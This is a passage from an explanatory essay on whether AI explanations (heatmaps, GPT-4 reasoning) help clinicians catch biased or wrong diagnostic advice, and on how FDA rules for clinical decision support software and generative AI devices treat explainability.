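The test in Indiana showed that something was wrong with the tool, and the heatmaps helped to identify the problem. A hospital deciding whether to buy the tool needs only the test, but a developer who wants to repair it also needs to know about the markers, perhaps to crop them out. No single heatmap could justify a diagnosis, but the heatmaps were still useful because the researchers could compare many images and check their suspicion with an experiment.

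### Could clinicians spot a biased model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations would help clinicians notice that a model was biased. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Two cases came without AI, to measure how accurate participants were on their own. In most of the others, they saw a model's predictions, some of which were systematically biased. A randomly chosen 226 participants also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

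Participants were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The ordinary model's predictions raised this to 75.9%, or to 77.4% with explanations. The biased predictions lowered it to 61.7%, or to 63.9% with explanations, a difference of about two points that could easily be due to chance.

The explanations did contain the clue. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps participants didn't recognise it because a coloured patch over the ribs also covers the lung behind them. They were also trying to diagnose a patient rather than investigate a model, and had only a few images, whereas Zech and colleagues had more than 100,000.

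The researchers used written cases and made the bias severe on purpose, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to ordinary practice. But a severe bias should also be the easiest to notice.

### More recent trials

Researchers have since run many studies of explanations in medical imaging, but most are weak. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans unaided, then with an AI prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap added. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might be due to practice alone, because the heatmap always came last.

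*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) used the same three stages with clinicians who were estimating the age of a fetus. The predictions reduced their errors. The explanations did not significantly change how much they trusted or relied on the model, but their confidence rose. Those who found the explanations helpful gave more high and low confidence scores and fewer middling ones, so they may have used the explanations to separate good predictions from doubtful ones. The others may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time.

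*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations improved people's decisions, but it included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. As in the loan officer example, people could have improved just by following the advice more often.

### Advice from a language model

The most encouraging result for explanations comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues' *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw advice from the language model GPT-4 in a different form: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications,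 or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

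The last two columns cover cases where the explanation was right or wrong along with the diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning also did 7.2 points better than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists judge when to follow or overrule the model.

The figures only partly support this. The group that saw the reasoning also got better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when asked to reason step by step. When the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice made the most difference, and another analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning. But radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as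 often as those who saw only a diagnosis. The list of five diagnoses made radiologists much more likely to accept a wrong answer, perhaps because a long list looks complete and discourages them from considering others.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups of radiologists. This may not be true in a clinic, where a doctor can examine the patient and order another test. GPT-4 is also far behind current models, and a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes for doctors to catch. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list of possible diagnoses could become more useful as models improve.

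### What doctors and patients say they want

Doctors often rate explanations highly. The same systematic review describes a survey of 97 clinicians who found heatmaps trustworthy and easy to understand. However, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites an earlier review in which clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations increased clinicians' trust, while those that were confusing or badly suited to the task had no effect or lowered it.

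Greater trust may also mean more overreliance, a problem that *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) calls the "white box paradox". In the GPT-4 trial, ratings of helpfulness were again a poor guide to performance. The radiologists rated all three kinds of advice about equally helpful, but made much better diagnoses with one than with the others.

Members of the public seem to agree with London that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each of 18 people who deliberated for five days. The jurors chose between more accurate AI systems and ones that were easier to explain. They preferred accuracy in both medical scenarios, one of which was matching donated kidneys to patients. In the two non-medical scenarios, one of which was recruitment, they valued explainability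 at least as much as accuracy. The kidney result counts against the argument that fair allocation requires explanations, though 36 jurors are a small sample, and a patient who had just been passed over for a kidney might choose differently.

### An explanation as a way out of regulation

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress made an exception for some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), sets out the four conditions in the statute:

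1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

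The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating what the software is for, which data it uses, how they built and tested it, and what is known or missing for the particular patient. Two examples in the guidance, both of software that ranks treatments using a database of clinical studies, show how important this information is.

| | Cancer tool | Depression tool |
|---|---|---|
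| Output | Ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs | Ranked list of authorised treatments |
| Does the doctor have time to review it? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it identify the patient data it uses? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it provide the full study reports? | Yes | No |
| Does it show which studies best match the patient? | Yes | No |
| Does it show warnings from the official labels? | Yes | No |
| Result | Not a device, if it meets the other three conditions | A device |

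The developer of the depression tool could meet the fourth condition by adding the reports, the matching studies and the warnings. It would not have to prove to the FDA that patients who receive the top-ranked treatment recover more often. For this kind of software, an explanation can legally take the place of FDA review. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the FDA's current policy can lower developers' costs and get products to market sooner, but explainability and review by clinicians remain the key requirement.

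The explanation that earns this advantage covers the evidence for a tool's advice and has little to do with the model's inner workings. The cancer tool gives doctors that evidence, much as Fok and Weld recommend, so they can read the closest study and decide whether it applies to their patient. A language model could conceivably do the same. Orrick expects black-box language models to remain regulated, but at a public briefing in March on the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software using a language model may meet the fourth condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. A model that cites the relevant guideline and shows how the patient fits it would have a better chance of meeting the condition than one that only offers a fluent rationale.

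The test is weak because it depends on whether the software is meant to let doctors review its advice, not on whether they do. The FDA recognises that people rely too much on automated advice, especially in a hurry, so software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, therefore remains a device however good its explanations are. But biased advice misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment even though they were answering a survey, not handling an emergency. The FDA says that developers may need to test whether doctors can review the advice, but it has no specific recommendations on how to do so.

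### What changed in 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. The four conditions stayed the same because only Congress can change them. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA considers such software too directive to meet the third condition, but now says it won't enforce the device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

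For example, a program can now estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, and give a single risk score, without the FDA treating it as a device in practice. If the program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA will still regulate it, because the doctor would have too little time to review the basis for the score. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision is not a fundamental shift toward deregulation. But the revision does make explanations more valuable, because they can now keep a wider range of products out of review.

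### What the FDA asks of the devices it reviews

Software that reads X-rays fails the first condition, so no explanation can exempt it. This affects most medical AI, since 1,059 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by the FDA (78%) are in radiology, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*.

For these devices, the FDA mainly wants evidence of safety and performance. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators jointly published principles on transparency. These call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer can therefore sell a device whose logic nobody can explain, if the evidence satisfies the agency.

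That evidence often falls short of what London's comparison with drugs would require. A common route to market, 510(k) clearance, requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not that it makes patients healthier. A University of Toronto team searched trial registries and published papers for all 1,357 devices. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* reports that the team could link only 2.5% of them to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Only three studies looked at outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search would have missed tests that manufacturers shared only with the FDA, but those are unlikely to include many large trials of patients' health.

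A hospital may therefore have to choose between an exempt tool that explains its advice and a cleared device that performed well on old scans, with no evidence that either helps patients. The experiments described here measured diagnoses and estimates, so they do not show whether explanations improve patients' health.

### Generative AI

The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices that use generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used it in a regulated way. In August the agency published a discussion paper whose main idea, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), is an approach modelled on the training and licensing of doctors. A device would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge and safe behaviour. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device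 on real cases or in a clinic without letting it affect care. Monitoring would continue after the device went on sale, and in return the FDA might accept more uncertainty before then.

This is close to London's position, because medical boards also license doctors for what they can do, without inspecting their brains. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is for discussion only and does not propose a policy.

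According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), the FDA received hundreds of comments. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is hard to reconcile with the exception for software that doctors can review, which assumes that doctors can evaluate it. A doctor can check whether a cited study supports the advice for one patient, but can't tell from a single explanation how often the tool overlooks a better study. Finding that out requires testing the tool on thousands of patients.
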